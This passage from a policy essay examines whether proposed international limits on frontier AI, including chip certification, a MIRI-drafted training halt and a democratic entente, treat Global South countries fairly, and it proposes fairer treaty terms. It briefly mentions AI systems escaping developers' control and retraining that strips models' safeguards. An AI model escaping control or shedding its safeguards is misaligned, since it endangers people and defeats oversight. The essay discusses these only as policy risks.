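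The larger problem is who sets the standard. Belfield expects safeguards to develop through the international AI summits that began in Britain in 2023. According to Belfield, the summits have had two tracks, a large one that includes China and many other countries, and a smaller one where American allies can advance more detailed agreements. A government could therefore attend every summit and still have no say in the standard it would later have to meet.

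*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that this certification plan and similar ones also rely on chips that measure their own use and on cryptographic proof that a training run followed the rules, neither of which is reliable enough yet. Until these tools are reliable, officials would have to judge a country's paperwork and promises, which would give them more room to favour friendly states. If China met every published safeguard and an agency made up of American allies still refused to certify it, the agreement would be ranking states by political alignment rather than conduct.

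Belfield wants the agency to share access and benefits as well as restrict chips. He mentions French proposals for a €500 million fund for AI in the public interest and a "1% AI" mechanism to pay for computing in developing countries. But he sets no deadline for such duties and no penalty for neglecting them. His main answer to the charge of unfairness is that American export controls already affect the whole world market and will continue anyway. Like Nye's defence of the NPT, this argument relies on a comparison with the likely alternative. It is a good reason to prefer conditional supply to a flat refusal, but it doesn't justify excluding importers from writing the conditions.

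### The general halt

The halt drafted by Scher and colleagues would restrict the incumbents first and most, because they are doing the training it would forbid. Scher and colleagues admit that the United States would give up its technological lead. The plan therefore largely escapes the charge against the NPT, that the powerful keep what they deny to others. The incumbents would keep one privilege, since companies could go on selling models they had already trained above the limit, while a newcomer could never lawfully build an equivalent. That privilege could be valuable over a halt lasting decades.

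The halt does much worse on who governs. Scher and colleagues say that decision-making power in the agreement "reflects the underlying geopolitical realities", and that it will be more flexible if few parties have to approve changes. This is a very clear example of what Simpson calls legalized hegemony, with two roughly equal powers whose superiority everyone else would recognize by signing. Scher's institute, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has since argued that the scheme could be effective without worldwide adoption if a coalition controlled advanced chips, the factories that make them and access to cloud computing. If that is true, the states that sign later will have little to bargain with, whereas weaker states could block the great powers' court at The Hague in 1907 because it needed their agreement.

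States outside the agreement would face force only for their conduct, if they tried to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues write of "rogue states", but they mean states that ignore the ban, not states with a certain kind of government. The danger lies in who judges the evidence. A data centre full of chips looks much the same whatever its owner intends, and in 2003 the United States and Britain invaded Iraq over weapons of mass destruction that Iraq did not have. Chip sales, by contrast, would depend on membership, whether or not a country outside the agreement had done anything dangerous.

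In return for other countries' restraint, the proposed AI halt would place stronger obligations on the incumbents than the NPT does, because they would have to stop training at once and put their chips under monitoring by a deadline. American and Chinese inspectors would each have a strong reason to catch the other side cheating, but a third country would have no comparable way to catch both.

The drafters want the restrictions to last until AI development is no longer catastrophically dangerous. They suggest several signs, such as years of proven success at making AI systems do what people intend, agreement among experts that the methods work, and a globally monitored project to continue development. Finke points out that companies will try to satisfy any such condition whether or not the risk has fallen, and that someone else may spend money to keep the limits after they stop being useful.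 A poor country could lose either way, and it also needs to know whether it could join the monitored project or would have to wait while the incumbents resumed development.

### The privileged group

Amodei's entente fails all five tests. It is also the closest of the proposals to anti-pluralism, because it begins by sorting states according to how they are governed. Its defenders can say that courts, elections and a free press restrain leaders who might misuse powerful AI. That is a better reason for sorting states than nineteenth-century jurists had when they asked whether Europeans would feel at home in Japan. But the coalition would decide who counted as a democracy, and recent American practice suggests that closeness to Washington would matter more than democratic government. In January 2025 the Commerce Department put India and Poland, both democracies, in its middle tier for access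 to chips. Its order of June 2026 went further and sorted individual engineers by nationality.

If Belfield's allied project copied the F-35 programme's paid membership tiers, joining would not depend on judgements about a country's character, but most African governments could not afford it.

### Where the comparison with nuclear weapons breaks down

The conference paper *Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) calls the common reliance on the NPT as a model for AI "fundamentally wrong". Some of the differences between nuclear weapons and AI weaken the TWAIL critique, while others strengthen it.

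The NPT divides states, but companies build most frontier AI. Chesterman (2025), in *Silicon Sovereigns*, suggests that the most important divide may be between public and private power rather than between North and South. By 2022, he notes, companies had released all but three of the dozens of significant models that Stanford University was tracking. He compares today's technology companies to the East India Company, which in his account controlled half of global trade in the early nineteenth century and had its own army. Simpson's theory doesn't explain corporate power well, since nobody recognizes a company as a great power, but the colonial history fits rather well. The East India Company ruled much of India under a British charter, so private business and imperial government worked together.

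A company can also cut off a foreign customer without a treaty or a vote, and the United Nations University notes that AI providers already limit access for geopolitical reasons. But Chesterman stresses that states keep great power over companies. In June 2026, for example, an American order forced Anthropic to switch off its two strongest models. If incumbents are to owe the rest of the world anything, their governments will have to accept the duty and then impose it on the companies.

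China complicates the view of AI as a contest between the West and its former colonies. It was represented at Bandung, but it is a recognized nuclear-weapon state and, together with the United States, now holds most advanced AI capability, as Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) observes. It is also courting countries it has left behind in AI. DWealth News' *Has AI Changed the Global Order?* says that 29 countries took part in creating a new AI cooperation organization in Shanghai, reportedly including Brazil, Indonesia, Senegal and South Africa. Joining might give these countries more choice, or only a second patron. Cai and Guan (2026), writing from Shanghai in *The Differentiated Global South*, describe a South whose members differ widely in infrastructure and influence and are unlikely to act as one.

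AI also has far more civilian uses than nuclear technology. Civilian and military uses were already hard to separate under the NPT, because enrichment plants can produce both reactor fuel and bomb material. With AI, the same model may help both a hospital and a criminal find weaknesses in the hospital's computers. UNDP's *The Next Great Divergence* (2026) compares AI to steam power, which helped to split the world into rich and poor countries in the nineteenth century. Chesterman says many people in developing countries worry less about misuse than about "missed uses". Trivedi's complaint about an "atomic apartheid" in civilian technology therefore applies more strongly to AI than it did to reactors.

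How much a poor country would lose depends on where governments set the limit and for how long. Belfield's restrictions cover a tiny share of chips, and the halt leaves existing models in use. But an AI limit is likely to tighten over time. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of capability falls by two-thirds each year, whereas the amount of uranium needed for a bomb does not shrink like this. At that rate, a model that needs 10²⁵ FLOP today would need only 10²⁴ in a little over two years. Governments would then have to lower the limit until it covered small companies and universities, or restrict research, as the drafters prefer. Scher suggests keeping algorithms and training data secret, and cites the American rule that information about nuclear weapon design is classified from the moment it is created.

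Secrecy would only partly hold back outsiders. Scher estimates that knowledge available from the open-source community might be several months behind the frontier. A chip agreement might then give incumbents a lead of months, which is far less than the permanent status of a nuclear-weapon state. But a short lead also gives incumbents a reason to stop others from publishing models, and poorer countries could lose most from that restriction.

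The danger is also less certain than that of nuclear bombs, whose effects were clear after August 1945. Scher and colleagues say that nobody knows what scale of training would produce particularly dangerous capabilities, so they want low limits. That is sensible if the worst outcome is extinction, but it means asking poor countries to give up possible benefits based on a forecast, and most of the forecasters live in countries that already have the technology. Finke finds plausible public support for limits in the United States and Britain but little data from most other places.

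### Would containment protect Southern peoples?

Supporters of confinement can answer the critique with TWAIL's own standard, that peoples matter more than governments. By that standard, a Kenyan farmer has no obvious interest in whether her government may train a superintelligence, but a very strong interest in nobody building one that kills her. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) says that catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone, anywhere builds superhuman AI with present methods. If so, an unequal halt would protect her as much as anyone in California.

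Abungu and colleagues elaborate on this argument by describing six harms. Automation could take away Southern countries' advantage in cheap labour, as Northern companies bring home work they now send abroad. Highly capable AI could also make wars more destructive, help authoritarian governments stay in power, manipulate people on an unprecedented scale, and further marginalize Southern cultures. Finally, developers may lose control of it altogether, which could cause deaths or even human extinction.

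But confinement would prevent only some of these harms. It might keep the most dangerous systems from armed groups in regions such as Africa, which saw more than 50 conflicts between non-state groups in 2017. It might also deny some tools to repressive governments, unless the incumbents sold them. It would not protect jobs, because the automation would come from the incumbents. It could make cultural dependence worse by leaving everyone with models from two countries. And it would reduce the risk of losing control of AI only if the incumbents stopped too, or were much more careful than everyone else.

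The protective argument supports a general halt far better than it supports the entente. Critics can add that colonial governments also promised protection. The Brussels Act aimed to suppress the slave trade, but it also kept rifles from people whom Europeans wanted to rule. Abungu and colleagues want everyone who cares about people in the Global South to use whatever influence they have over how companies develop the technology, rather than leave the matter to the incumbents.

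If the danger is as great as MIRI believes, a farmer whose government never got a vote still gains from an unfair halt, and she would lose if her government broke it in protest. The unfairness the critics identify is a good reason for her government to demand better terms, but not to build a superintelligence.

### Open models and dependence

The developer of an open-weight model publishes its trained settings, so anyone can download, run and adapt it. A company that offers a closed model keeps it on its own computers or a partner's, and users send requests to it over the internet. Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, argues in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that restricting open models would deepen the South's dependence without making the world much safer.

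His argument begins with computing power. He cites a 2024 count by Vili Lehdonvirta and colleagues, who found public cloud data centres in 39 countries, 30 of which offered the type of chip used for AI. China and the United States together had 49 of the cloud regions with such chips, and the rest of the world had 52. Countries without the hardware to train a large model can still download a small one and adapt it on ordinary servers. If governments banned open models, these countries could still rent closed ones, but they could not inspect them, retrain them freely for local languages and laws, or keep them running after a foreign supplier withdrew.

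Cheaper services would not solve this. Gomes reports that the price of running a system at the level of GPT-3.5, OpenAI's 2022 model, fell more than 280-fold in two years, but that is the price of using models that someone else has trained. NYU DRI's *The Infrastructure of Intelligence Is the New Development Divide* calls the resulting condition "computational dependence". It recommends open systems that let a country switch suppliers, though it says this falls short of full sovereignty. CSIS's *An Open Door* says developing countries see a danger of "digital colonialism" if they can neither adapt existing models nor build new ones.

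Politicians with different aims make the same point. At the Paris AI summit in February 2025, the Indian prime minister, Narendra Modi, called for open-source systems, according to *The AI Race* (Uribe Terán, 2025). The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, said there that restricting AI development would "unfairly benefit incumbents". Vance was arguing against regulating the industry in general, and his government continued to restrict chips.

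Gomes also doubts that restriction works. He expects people who lose legal access to turn to smugglers, unmonitored services or suppliers outside Western rules. In one case, American prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of restricted Nvidia chips in about eight months. He adds that closed models share the weakness people fear in open ones, which is that retraining can remove their safeguards. Researchers did this to both kinds with as few as ten harmful examples, spending less than 20 cents on the closed model.

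That comparison is weaker than Gomes suggests. A company can watch how customers retrain its closed model and cut off anyone who abuses it, but it cannot recall an open model that thousands of people have downloaded. Gomes accepts that the risks of open models are inseparable from their power to equalize access. He proposes building safeguards into chips, which would record large training runs and limit unapproved ones, under an international body similar to the IAEA. The technology is not ready, and it could bring the dependence back in another form, since whoever controlled the approvals would control the computers. The civil society groups in Geneva raised the related problem that even open models often depend on closed commercial systems for hosting and distribution.

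The case for openness is therefore strong for models well behind the frontier, which give poorer countries most of the practical benefits and which others have already released. It is much weaker for a new model that could help someone attack a power grid or make a biological weapon. If one rule covered both kinds of model, restricting release would take useful tools from the South, while allowing it would spread dangerous ones to everybody, including the South.

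### Terms that would meet the critique

A restriction that addressed the critique would set one limit for everyone and include rules for models that already exceed it. Incumbents could retire those models by a fixed date or offer supervised access to them on the same terms in every country, but they could not keep their advantage for as long as the halt lasted.

States without frontier AI would also need real power in the governing body. For example, any permanent change could require a majority of incumbents and a separate majority of all other parties. Scher and colleagues reasonably worry that a new discovery might make the limits too loose within weeks. The council could be allowed to tighten them at once, provided that the change expired after a few months unless the wider membership confirmed it. Inspectors from third countries should be able to enter American and Chinese sites, and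 neither government should be able to veto a finding against itself.

Sanctions should be based on published rules about conduct. A country accused of breaking them should see the evidence and answer it before an independent panel, except where delay would plainly be disastrous. Unlike India's waiver, any exemption should be open to every state that makes the same commitments.

The incumbents' duties should have deadlines and penalties for missing them, which Nye's conditions for nuclear deterrence lacked. The incumbents could pay for the public computing facility that the civil society groups want, with part of its capacity reserved for universities and hospitals so that the benefits reached people and not only ministries. A government that missed a payment could lose its vote, or more monitored computing power could be released to the countries it had failed. Either penalty would be safer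 than automatically ending a halt, which would expose everyone to the danger again because a few governments had failed to pay.

Finally, the agreement should expire unless its members renew it, and renewal should require the consent of a majority of states without frontier AI. Finke's fixed first period could work this way if experts from those states helped write the conditions for raising the limits. For a halt, mainly the governance would have to change, since its central ban already treats states alike. Conditional supply would need a certifying agency that importers helped run. The entente would have to admit states based on what they do with AI instead of how they are governed, and share control with them once they joined.
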